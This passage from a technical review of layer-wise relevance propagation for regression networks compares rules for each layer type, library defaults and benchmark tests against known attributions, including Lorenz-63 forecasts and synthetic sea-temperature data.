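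Two findings suggest that these maps are not just copies of the scan. The children's maps changed when the researchers used the original network instead of the adapted one, although the scans were the same. An earlier brain-age study they cite also found that Guided Backpropagation gave results similar to covering parts of the scan and measuring the change in the prediction. Even so, an averaged map of high values does not show which features made a brain look younger than its age.

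In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the version multiplied by the input on networks that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For one of their two datasets, they reversed the binding scores and shifted them so that higher meant stronger binding and the lowest value was zero. But a non-negative target does not remove the negative output weights, so an atom that weakens the binding can still drop out of the map. A chemist trying to improve the drug would want to know about that atom.

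The researchers compared Guided Backpropagation with Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and a relative of SHAP. The four methods agreed only modestly on which atoms mattered. The atoms they agreed on were often close to the protein. In one group of drugs, up to 76 percent of them were within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket. This result supports the consensus of the four methods, but Guided Backpropagation alone may do better or worse.

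Scribano, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation for ArUco-Free RGB-Based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, use a network to estimate the position and rotation of an object from a photograph. They point out that methods for classifiers suppress negative gradients because these lower the class score, but that suppressing them makes no sense when the output is an angle between −π and π, so they kept both signs. They still call the method Guided Backpropagation but describe it as the derivative of the output with respect to the image, which is the plain gradient.

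Their maps suggested that the network relied partly on printed markers around the objects, which the dataset's makers had used to measure the true positions. The researchers checked this by using a generative model to replace the markers with background clutter. For one object, an ape figure, the same network's average position error rose from 5.4 to 22.8 millimetres, and its rotation error rose from 4.0 to 16.2 degrees. A network trained on the edited images did equally well on the original and edited images by the main accuracy measure, so the editing had not made the photographs unusable.

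## Choosing a rule for each type of layer

A composite assigns different LRP rules to different layers of one network. The earlier remedy for wrong signs, which uses LRP-0 at the output and alpha1beta0 below it, is a simple example. Deep networks usually need a composite because LRP-0 keeps the sign of every contribution but gives noisy scores when there are many layers, while the rules that reduce this noise do it by weakening or discarding negative contributions. In a regression network, it therefore makes sense to use rules that preserve signs near the output, where a mistake can reverse the signs of the whole map, and to add only as much noise reduction below as the network needs.

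### The output and the dense layers

LRP-0 suits the linear output neuron because it keeps the correct signs when the prediction is negative, whereas the AlphaBeta rule reverses them. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) warns that the same reversal can also occur in classifiers, because their outputs are not always positive.

LRP-epsilon is the usual choice for the dense layers under the output. It also keeps signs, but its stabiliser, ε, can absorb a considerable amount of relevance. A neuron with a positive sum z passes on the fraction z/(z + ε) of its relevance. If z is 0.05, the neuron loses 17 percent of its relevance with ε = 0.01 and two thirds with ε = 0.1. If z is 5, it loses at most 2 percent with either value.

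The right ε therefore depends on the typical size of the sums in each layer. Converting the output from standardised values to euros makes the output sum much larger but doesn't change the hidden sums, so an ε that is negligible at the output may still be too large in the hidden layers. A simple check is to divide ε by ten and repeat the backward pass. If the scores change noticeably, the original ε was affecting the explanation.

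For a tabular network with two or three dense layers, using LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in every layer is often enough. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image network.

### Why LRP-0 becomes noisy in deep networks

The example network shows how the noise arises. Its first hidden neuron switches off between the inputs (1, 1.49) and (1, 1.51). The prediction changes only from −19.8 to −20.2, but the LRP-0 score of x1 drops from 13 to 4 and that of x2 rises from −32.8 to −24.2.

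Just before it switches off, h1 has an activation of 0.02 and a relevance of 0.06. The contributions it receives from the layer below are 3 and −2.98. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their sum, 0.02, and multiplies the result by the relevance, which gives scores of 9 and −8.94. So a neuron that barely affects the prediction adds two large scores of opposite sign to the explanation.

A deep network has thousands of neurons, so almost any input is close to the switching point of some of them, and the large factors can multiply from layer to layer. The resulting map has many strong positive and negative scores next to each other that change abruptly when the input changes slightly. LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input in a ReLU network, and the gradient has the same problem, which researchers call gradient shattering. Samek and colleagues also relate the noise to the reference point of LRP-0, which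 is zero and usually far from any real input.

The large scores correctly describe the network's slope in a very small region around the input, but a user who asks why a house is expensive rarely wants such a local explanation.

### LRP-gamma for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image or time series. Noise reduction helps most in these layers because networks often stack many of them. Samek and colleagues argue that the effect of a single pixel is hard to identify there, and that it is more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels. Favouring positive contributions assigns relevance in this way.

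LRP-gamma does this without discarding the negative contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j \left(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+\right)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} \left(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+\right)} R_k$$

Here $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. With γ = 0 it is LRP-0. For a very large γ, the terms with γ dominate the numerator and the denominator, γ cancels, and the fraction approaches

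$$\frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}$$

If no activation is negative, this is the alpha1beta0 rule. The table shows the transition at input A = (2, 1), with LRP-0 at the output and LRP-gamma in the layer below.

| γ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 26 | −22 |
| 0.25 | 21.7 | −17.7 |
| 1 | 17.1 | −13.1 |
| 10 | 12.8 | −8.8 |
| Unlimited (alpha1beta0) | 12 | −8 |

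The scores in every row add up to 4, but their sizes depend heavily on γ, so anyone who reports scores in euros or degrees should also report γ.

Even a small γ removes most of the jump at the switching point. With γ = 0.25, the contributions to h1 at (1, 1.49) become 3.75 and −2.98. Their sum is 0.77 instead of 0.02, and h1 adds 0.29 and −0.23 to the scores. The total score of x1 then falls from 3.4 to 3.1 between the two inputs, instead of from 13 to 4.

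LRP-gamma is safe in this respect only where the neuron's sum is positive, as it is for an active ReLU. At the output for input B, the contributions are 3 and −12, so the denominator is −9 + 3γ, which is zero at γ = 3. With γ = 4, h1 would receive −45 and h2 would receive 36, both with the wrong sign.

Negative inputs cause a similar fault. A negative input times a positive weight makes a negative contribution, which the formula strengthens because the weight is positive. At (−1, −2), LRP-0 gives −9 to x1 and 12 to x2, but the formula with γ = 1 in the lower layer gives 9 and −6. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, avoid this by applying γ to positive contributions instead of positive weights. Their version gives −1.8 and 4.8, which have the correct signs. It approaches alpha1beta0 whatever the signs of the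 inputs.

Binder and colleagues also warn that a small γ can bring the denominator close to zero. The required γ depends on the architecture. A supplement to the later version, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), shows maps for SwinV2-Tiny, an image transformer, in which γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1,000 is appropriate. SwinV2-Tiny presumably needs such a large γ because its neurons, unlike active ReLUs, often have negative sums. At γ = 1,000, however, the rule is close to alpha1beta0 and retains little of the negative information.

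The same supplement reports tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers. Faithfulness deteriorated when γ was too low or when β in the AlphaBeta rule was too high. A theoretical reason to be careful with β is that the scores of alpha2beta1 can become far larger than the prediction in a deep network. Binder and colleagues derive a worst-case upper bound for the sum of the positive scores. If the starting relevance is 1, this bound quadruples with each layer under alpha2beta1 but stays at 1 under alpha1beta0.

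Alpha1beta0 remains an option for convolutions and has no parameter to set. Samek and colleagues suggest trying it first in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, but that advice comes mostly from work on classifiers. LRP-gamma with a moderate γ is the better starting point for a regression output that can fall below its reference value, because alpha1beta0 removes every negative contribution inside the layers that use it.

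### Pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small windows of neighbouring values. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so LRP-0 applies directly. For max pooling, the usual approach assigns all the relevance to the largest value in the window, because only that value affected the output. *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, a manual page for the R package innsight, describes an alternative that divides the relevance equally over the window. This avoids maps in which most scores are zero, but it assigns relevance to values that had no effect on the output. Neither option changes the sign of the relevance.

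Batch normalisation needs more care. During training, this layer rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance in the current batch of examples. Once training ends, the mean μ and variance σ² are fixed, and the layer only multiplies by a constant and adds another. The program can therefore merge it into the linear or convolutional layer before it. If that layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the normalisation has scale $s$, shift $t$ and a small stabiliser δ, the merged layer has

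$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}}\,(b - \mu) + t$$

Merging batch normalisation into the linear layer before it leaves the predictions unchanged. Skipping the normalisation layer in the backward pass instead can reverse the signs of the relevance scores. Suppose that batch normalisation follows the first hidden sum of the example network, 3x1 − 2x2, multiplying it by −1 and adding 6. At input A the sum is 4 and the result is 2. The merged layer computes −3x1 + 2x2 + 6, so LRP-0 divides a relevance of 2 into −6 for x1, 2 for x2 and 6 for the bias. If the program passes the 2 through the normalisation unchanged, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets −1. These scores add up to 2, but both have the wrong sign.

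This shortcut is easy to choose by accident. innsight offers it as the option "pass", and one of the ready-made composites in *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers*, the documentation of the Julia package RelevancePropagation.jl, applies it to batch normalisation. It is better to merge the layers before running such a composite.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give formulas for merging normalisation layers in less convenient arrangements. When the normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the edges of the image, the merged bias varies with position, which a standard convolution cannot represent. In DenseNets, an architecture with many cross-connections, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the convolution. They swap the normalisation and the ReLU, adjust the ReLU's threshold, and then merge the normalisation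 into the convolution.

They tested the effect on image classifiers by blurring regions in order of relevance and measuring how far the correct class's score fell. Each cell in the table gives the faithfulness before merging, then after it. Higher is better.

| Network | Alpha1beta0 throughout | Alpha2beta1 composite | LRP-epsilon with alpha1beta0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.39 |
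| ResNet-18 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.26, 0.33 |

The gain is large for DenseNet-121 but small or absent for most of the others, and one combination became clearly worse. These results alone are a modest reason to merge. In regression, the stronger reason is the sign, which was not examined separately in this test.

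Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. The sum is linear, so LRP-0 can split the relevance in proportion to the two values. Otsuki and colleagues extend LRP to ResNets by splitting relevance where the two paths meet, in a way that guarantees conservation. If the two values are 10 and −9, however, they sum to 1, so a proportional split multiplies the relevance by 10 and −9. A reply in *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a discussion among users of the Zennit library, describes unstable maps from combining LRP-gamma with a similar treatment of ResNets.

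### The input layer

The inputs can be negative, or have a zero with no special meaning, so the first layer of weights often gets its own rule. The bounded-input rule is for values with a known minimum $l_i$ and maximum $h_i$, such as pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)} R_j$$

For a positive weight, the numerator is the weight times the input's distance from its minimum. For a negative weight, it is the absolute value of the weight times the input's distance from its maximum, so the numerator is never negative. An input with a negative weight receives relevance for being below its maximum. Unlike LRP-0, the rule can give relevance to a black pixel with a value of zero.

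The w-squared rule uses only the squared weights, and the flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share. The next table compares these rules at input A, with LRP-0 at the output and bounds of 0 and 4 for both inputs.

| Rule in the first layer | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 26 | −22 |
| W-squared | 7.8 | −3.8 |
| Bounded-input | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Flat | 2 | 2 |

The second input, x2, lowers the prediction at A, but only the first two rules give it a negative score. The w-squared rule gets the sign right partly by luck, because x2 has its largest weight to the neuron that lowers the output. None of the three special rules can show that an input raised one neuron and lowered another, because they give all of a neuron's inputs relevance of the same sign.

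LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon is the best choice in the first layer for standardised tabular variables. These variables have no natural bounds, and using the lowest and highest values in the training data as bounds would let a single outlier affect every explanation.

The loss is smaller for photographs, because the user mostly wants to know which region mattered, not whether one pixel was too bright. The bounded-input rule fits that purpose. If the program standardises the pixels, it must convert the bounds in the same way for each colour channel. Bounds that are too low can also make the maps unstable, according to the reply in *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*.

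The flat rule makes a map coarser and easier to read. Each convolutional neuron spreads its relevance over the patch of the image it covers, so the map shows which regions the network used but not which features it detected there. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the rule unsuitable for dense layers, where each neuron would spread its relevance over all the inputs. In satellite images or climate maps, whose channels measure different quantities, the flat rule would also give each channel the same score.

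### Evidence from image classifiers

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to compare composites with single rules quantitatively. Their composite used LRP-epsilon in the dense layers, the AlphaBeta rule in the convolutional layers and, in some versions, the flat rule in the first layer. They applied it to two classifiers, CaffeNet (on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images) and the deeper VGG-16 (on 50,000 ImageNet photographs).

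In both collections, people had drawn boxes around the objects. The researchers measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box of the correct object. They first confirmed that covering the object reduced the class score more than covering the background did, so a faithful map should concentrate on the object. In the table, small objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

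| Method | Pascal VOC, all | Pascal VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with alpha2beta1 and flat | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite with alpha1beta0 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.710 | 0.312 |
| Alpha1beta0 throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
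| Same score for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The composites did clearly better on small objects. But for ImageNet objects of all sizes, the composite with alpha1beta0 did slightly worse than alpha1beta0 alone. LRP-0 did relatively badly on VGG-16, which the researchers attribute to gradient shattering in the deeper network. Alpha1beta0 did worst on Pascal VOC, where an image often contains several kinds of object. It tended to highlight all of them, whichever class the researchers asked about.

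The measure uses only the location of positive relevance, so the study supports using composites to reduce noise but does not test the signs and amounts of relevance, which matter in regression. The measure also needs a box to compare the relevance with, and a temperature forecast has no such box when its correct explanation covers half the globe.

Pahde and colleagues later searched for the best γ in each part of a VGG-13 classifier. They divided its layers into four groups: early, middle and late convolutions, and dense layers. For each group they tried a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10, and they tested all 1,296 combinations with and without merging batch normalisation.

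High γ values in the early convolutions appeared to help with faithfulness, locating the object and producing concise maps. The γ of the dense layers had the most influence on how much the map changed when the researchers asked about a different class. But a different combination scored best on each measure, so the search did not produce one best composite. The best choice can also depend on the task. Samek and colleagues cite tests on a network that answers questions about images, in which using alpha1beta0 in every layer did better than a composite.

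A regression user can use the search method without adopting the winning settings. Pahde and colleagues suggest choosing LRP settings that imitate a method that needs more computation, such as SHAP. If the network has few inputs, the user could calculate Shapley values for a sample of predictions and choose the γ whose relevance scores are closest to them, measured in the output's units, such as euros or degrees. This would test the signs and sizes of the scores, which the image studies mostly left out.

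### Recurrent, graph and transformer networks

Some architectures multiply two computed values, which the rules so far do not cover. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process time series step by step, multiply a signal by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Suppose the signal is −4, the gate is 0.5 and their product of −2 has a relevance of −2. Samek and colleagues describe three ways to share it:

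- all of it to the signal, which gets −2
- in proportion to the two values, which gives −2.29 to the signal and 0.29 to the gate
- half each, which gives −1 to both

They report that the first option clearly performed best in simulations and language tasks with standard LSTMs. The proportional option also fails when the signal is −0.5 and the gate is 0.5, because their sum is zero. For the linear parts of an LSTM, earlier studies used LRP-epsilon, which suits regression because the signals can have either sign.

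Giving all the relevance to the signal leaves none for an input that affects the prediction only by opening or closing a gate. In a river-flow model, for example, temperature might control a gate that determines whether the network stores precipitation as snow. The precipitation would then get relevance in the explanation, but the temperature would not.

Graph networks such as SchNet, the molecular network in the earlier energy study, update each atom by summing information from its neighbours. LRP-0 and LRP-gamma can handle that sum like any other linear layer. But SchNet also multiplies the neighbours' information by a filter computed from the distance between the atoms. If the backward pass treats this filter as a constant, the distances get no relevance, just as the inputs of an LSTM gate get none.

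Transformers use attention, which computes weights for the different parts of the input and multiplies these weights by other computed values. AttnLRP, an extension of LRP for transformers, divides the relevance equally between the two factors of such a product. When a product has more than two factors, the result depends on which ones the program multiplies first. For a × b × c, computing a × b first gives half the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b. Computing b × c first gives half to a instead, although the function is the same.

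*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP has this fault and confirms it in a small attention model for handwritten digits. An alternative treats the attention weights as constants, like the gates of an LSTM. Its relevance scores agreed better with the effect of removing parts of the input, especially in the middle and late layers, but AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete many parts in order of relevance. Neither result concerns regression, so the choice for a forecasting transformer is still open.

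### Biases and software defaults

Even with a suitable rule in each layer, total relevance can change between layers because of how the software counts biases. In *Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*, the user Shreyas911 reported that the alpha1beta0, w-squared and bounded-input rules did not conserve relevance in iNNvestigate, a library for Keras networks. For alpha1beta0, the user traced this to the denominator, which includes the positive bias once, while the numerators leave it out.

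Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a neuron, the bias adds 4, and the neuron has a relevance of 12. The library's formula gives the inputs 6 and 2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 4. This is the standard treatment of the bias as an extra neuron, so the lost relevance is not necessarily a programming error. The user's proposed correction counts the bias once for each input and gives 7.5 and 4.5. This conserves relevance but shifts it towards the smaller contribution. Leaving out the bias gives 9 and 3. The user found that iNNvestigate's option for ignoring biases improved conservation but did not make it exact.

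Another entry in iNNvestigate's issue list, from January 2024, concerns negative scores under alpha1beta0 in a ResNet. The rule can produce negative scores without a bug if the starting relevance is negative. Otherwise, a likely cause is a layer that does not follow the rule, such as batch normalisation.

The documentation of the main libraries also reflects their origin in classification. The comparison below uses Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, Captum's *LRP*, iNNvestigate's method list and innsight's manual page.

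| Library | What the user gets | What to check for regression |
|---|---|---|
| Zennit (PyTorch) | A choice of rules and composites. The tutorial explains an image classifier | The starting relevance, and whether the composite ends in a flat rule |
| Captum (PyTorch) | The output as the starting relevance, and rules set for each layer | Noise in deep convolutional networks |
| iNNvestigate (Keras) | Ready-made methods that the user selects by name | Positive-only rules at the output, and biases |
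| innsight (R) | LRP-0 in every layer, without the last activation function | The value of α, and what the scores add up to |

Captum's source code imports LRP-epsilon and no other specific rule, so Captum presumably applies it to any layer to which the user has not assigned a rule. For regression, the signed defaults of Captum and innsight are safer than a composite designed for photographs.

Zennit's tutorial starts the backward pass from a list that contains 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all the others. Starting from 1 only rescales the map if the output is positive. At input B, where the prediction is −9, LRP-0 would give −1.44 to x1 and 2.44 to x2, which are the correct scores divided by −9, so both signs are wrong. For regression, the starting relevance should be the prediction itself, as in the examples in *Drop-in replacements*, the documentation of LXT, a library for transformers.

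innsight's parameter for the AlphaBeta rule can also cause trouble. According to the package's source file, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, the default α is 0.5. Conservation then requires the negative contributions to share the other half of the relevance, with the same sign as the positive ones. At input A, both x1 and x2 would get a score of 2, and nothing would show that x2 lowered the prediction. Setting α to 1 or 2 gives the usual versions of the rule.

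innsight also leaves out the last activation function by default. This avoids the very large factors that a softplus output can cause, but the scores then add up to the sum before the softplus. If that sum is 0.01 and the predicted rainfall is 0.70 millimetres, the explanation divides up 0.01, and its scores are not in millimetres.

The following settings are a reasonable starting point for a regression network with ReLU layers and, where they apply, for the other architectures.

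| Layer type | Suggested rule | Effect on sign | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear output | LRP-0 | Keeps all signs | Division by zero if the prediction is exactly zero |
| Dense hidden layer | LRP-epsilon with a small ε | Keeps all signs | A large ε shrinks the scores |
| Convolution | LRP-gamma, or alpha1beta0 for non-negative outputs | LRP-gamma weakens negative contributions, alpha1beta0 drops them | The size of the scores depends on γ |
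| Max pooling | All relevance to the largest value | None | Many scores of zero |
| Average pooling | LRP-0 | Keeps all signs | Large scores if the pooled values nearly cancel |
| Batch normalisation | Merge into the adjoining layer | None after merging | Skipping the layer can reverse signs |
| Skip connection | LRP-0 | Keeps all signs | Very large scores if the two paths nearly cancel |
| Input layer, standardised variables | LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon | Keeps all signs | No relevance for a variable at its average |
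| Input layer, pixels | Bounded-input rule | Same sign for all inputs of a neuron | Wrong bounds make the map unstable |
| LSTM gate | All relevance to the signal | Keeps the sign of the relevance | No credit for inputs that act only through gates |
| Attention | Constant attention weights, or AttnLRP | Depends on the values and the rule | Little evidence from regression networks |

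## Regression tests in which the right attribution is known

The advice on which rule to use in which layer rests mostly on arithmetic and on tests with image classifiers. Comparing the relevance scores with the correct attributions would be more convincing, but for most regression networks nobody knows the correct attributions. A dataset of house prices lists each house's sale price but not how many euros each feature added. People then tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, but a sensible-looking explanation can describe a strategy that the network never used.

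Researchers need unusual data to know the right attribution. They can calculate each input's effect from the equations of a physical system, generate data from a formula whose terms they chose, or corrupt a clean signal at known positions. The tests based on physical equations and on chosen formulas favour LRP-0 or its close relatives over alpha1beta0. But the known attributions describe the data, and the network may have learned a different relationship.

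### A forecast checked against its own equations

The most recent test, by Higgs and colleagues, uses their network for the Lorenz-63 system. Three equations determine how fast the system's three variables change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The network receives the three values at one moment and predicts what they will be 0.25 time units later. Its R² on held-out data is 0.9999.

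The equations also determine how a small change in the starting values alters the outcome. In the last equation, for example, a slight increase in y raises the growth rate of z by x times that increase. Following such effects through the 25 small steps of the forecast gives nine derivatives, one for each pair of input and output. This calculation, which meteorologists call the tangent-linear model, does not involve the neural network.

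Explanation methods calculate different things, so Higgs and colleagues made three references from these derivatives:

- the derivatives themselves, to match the plain gradient
- the derivatives multiplied by the current state, to match Gradient × Input and LRP
- the derivatives averaged along a path from a reference state and multiplied by the distance from it, to match Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

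They compared each method with each reference at 500 points, using four measures:

- sign agreement, the share of scores with the correct sign, leaving out the quarter of cases where the true effect is smallest
- dominant-variable accuracy, the share of cases in which the method picks the right input as the most important, where guessing would succeed one time in three
- rank correlation, which compares the order of the three inputs
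- magnitude correlation, which compares the sizes of all the scores without their signs

Correct signs are easier to get than correct magnitudes. Attribution methods had the right sign in 90 to 100 percent of cases when compared with the matching reference, and in 65 to 76 percent when compared with the reference for the other kind of attribution. Magnitude correlation fell much further, from 0.86–0.99 to 0.19–0.33. A test that only counted correct signs could therefore score a method fairly well even if it computed the wrong kind of attribution.

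### How alpha1beta0 did on the Lorenz system

Higgs and colleagues also compared the methods with each other. The table adds LRP-gamma and the correlations without signs to the earlier figures on how closely the methods match Gradient × Input.

| Rule | Correlation with signs | Correlation without signs |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Alpha1beta0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

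Alpha1beta0 does worse when the signs no longer count because shared signs can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose two sets of normally distributed scores always have the same sign, half of them positive, but their sizes are unrelated. Their signed correlation is still 2/π, or about 0.64. A signed correlation of 0.68 therefore does not require much agreement about size, and the 0.50 measured without signs is the better guide for anyone who wants to read the scores as amounts.

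Alpha1beta0 is again the exception in the comparison with the matching physical reference. Higgs and colleagues explicitly exclude it from the range of 0.86 to 0.99 for magnitude correlation, so its value was presumably lower. They do not exclude it from the range of 90 to 100 percent for sign agreement. This pattern is plausible because they used alpha1beta0 only in the penultimate layer and LRP-epsilon in the others, including the output layer, where a negative prediction would otherwise reverse the signs.

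The test therefore probably understates what alpha1beta0 does when a program applies it in every layer, which would restrict each map to one sign. Even in a single layer, alpha1beta0 produced results that differed from those of the other LRP rules. LRP-gamma, which Higgs and colleagues also used only in the penultimate layer, stayed as close to Gradient × Input as LRP-epsilon did. This supports the earlier preference for LRP-gamma when both signs matter, although a network with three hidden layers hardly needs the noise reduction that either rule is used for.

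### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate sensitivities

The states of the Lorenz system trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. Within a wing, nearby starting points stay close for the length of the forecast. In the narrow corridor between the wings, a tiny change decides which wing the system enters next, so forecasts are harder.

Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations tended to be better where the forecasts were worse. At each point, they measured how unevenly the system amplifies small errors, as the ratio of the amplification in the most amplified direction to that in the least. This ratio is high in the corridor. As it rose, the forecast error rose, but for six of the seven methods the explanation's error relative to the matching reference fell, with correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. They name alpha1beta0 as an exception, with a correlation of +0.24.

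Their explanation is that training corrects only those mistakes that reduce accuracy. In the corridor, a network with the wrong sensitivities would put some forecasts in the wrong wing. Within a wing, many different sets of sensitivities lead to almost the same forecast, so training can leave the network with a wrong set and almost no loss of accuracy. An R² of 0.9999 therefore does not prove that the network responds to each variable as the real system does.

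The argument is convincing, but the evidence for the full claim is less direct than it seems. The correlation between the forecast error and the ratio was only 0.23, and the link between good forecasts and poor explanations depends on combining that weak trend with the stronger one. The references in the corridor may also be easier to match. If one direction dominates a set of nine derivatives, a method that gets this direction right will get most of the set right.

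Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case. Real weather models have thousands or millions of variables, and their tangent-linear versions only approximate the real atmosphere, because nobody has its exact equations of motion at the model's scale.

### A formula with 458 known contributions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an earlier regression benchmark from a formula they made up. The inputs imitate maps of sea surface temperature, with one value for each of 458 grid points. Each value is the difference from the normal temperature, and neighbouring points are correlated in the same way as in real observations. The output is a sum of separate functions, one per point:

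$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Because the terms do not interact, the contribution of grid point i relative to normal conditions is $C_i(x_i)$. Each function consists of straight segments with different slopes, so a little warming at one location might raise the output and further warming might lower it. The researchers generated a million maps, trained a ReLU network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them, and explained its predictions for the other 100,000. The network's R² was slightly above 99 percent, compared with 65 percent for a linear regression.

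For each test map, they calculated the correlation between the scores and the true contributions. Gradient × Input and LRP-0, which are equivalent in this network, averaged about 0.8. Integrated Gradients and a simple occlusion method, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the prediction, also averaged about 0.8. The plain gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution, averaged almost zero.

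Because all the values in an alpha1beta0 map have the same sign, the researchers compared these maps with two altered versions of the true attribution. They set all negative contributions to zero in one version and removed the minus signs in the other. When the prediction was negative, they also reversed the sign of the correlation. A made-up example with four grid points and a prediction of 2 shows what these changes do.

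| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Correlation with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha1beta0 map | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| True contributions | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Negative ones set to zero | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Minus signs removed | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The alpha1beta0 maps matched the absolute values of the true attribution better than they matched the true attribution with its negative contributions removed. If the rule showed only the inputs that raised the output, the second match should have been better. The rule was therefore highlighting both the important inputs that raised the output and those that lowered it, and giving them the same sign. In one example with a positive prediction, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output, although the Atlantic had lowered it.

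The researchers did not see this mixing when they applied alpha1beta0 to a linear model. That makes sense, because the mixing occurs when an input increases the activation of hidden neurons even though it lowers the output overall, and a linear model has no hidden neurons.

Even after the minus signs were removed from the true attributions, alpha1beta0 scored consistently below LRP-0. In the Atlantic example, its correlation with the adjusted truth was 0.58, while LRP-0's correlation with the unaltered truth was about 0.82. Mamalakis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that alpha1beta0 ignores all negative contributions inside the network. Removing the signs favors alpha1beta0, because the comparison then tests only the sizes of the attributions. The unadjusted comparison is the relevant one for someone who has to know whether a feature raised or lowered a price.

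However, a correlation of 0.8 does not show that the scores are right in degrees or euros, because it would be the same if every score were 69 times too large, as happened in the kelvin example when the software left out the bias. The correlations in the Lorenz test have the same limitation. The earlier wind-turbine study, which compared attributed and actual power losses, is a rare test in physical units.

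### Circles and squares

The best-known result in favour of a composite comes from a classification test. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated images of 65 × 65 pixels containing circular and square frames. A convolutional network classified each image by which shape covers more area, with more than 99 percent accuracy. In a correct explanation of the answer "circles", the pixels of the circles have positive scores, those of the squares have negative scores, and the empty background has scores of zero.

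The table gives approximate correlations with this answer for a few example images.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 in dense layers, alpha1beta0 in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| LRP-0, Integrated Gradients or Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Alpha1beta0 in every layer | 0.1–0.2 |

Over many images, the composite without the flat rule remained the best and alpha1beta0 the worst. Both use the same rule in the convolutional layers, but using LRP-0 in the dense layers was enough to restore the signs, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the example network.

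The advantage over LRP-0 is harder to interpret. The attribution assumed to be correct gives every pixel of a frame the same importance, but the network might recognise a square mainly by its corners. Alpha1beta0 smooths the map in the convolutional layers, and a smooth map will match a uniform attribution better than a noisy map will, whether or not the network treats all the pixels alike. Some of the apparent noise in the LRP-0 map may accurately reflect how the network uses the pixels.

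One could easily turn this into a regression test by training a network to output the difference in area. In one of the images, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180. The output should be 90, with a score of 1 for each pixel in a square and −1 for each pixel in the circle. This would test the amounts as well as the signs, and include negative outputs. As it stands, the study supports using signed rules near the output but provides little evidence about whether a composite gets the amounts right.

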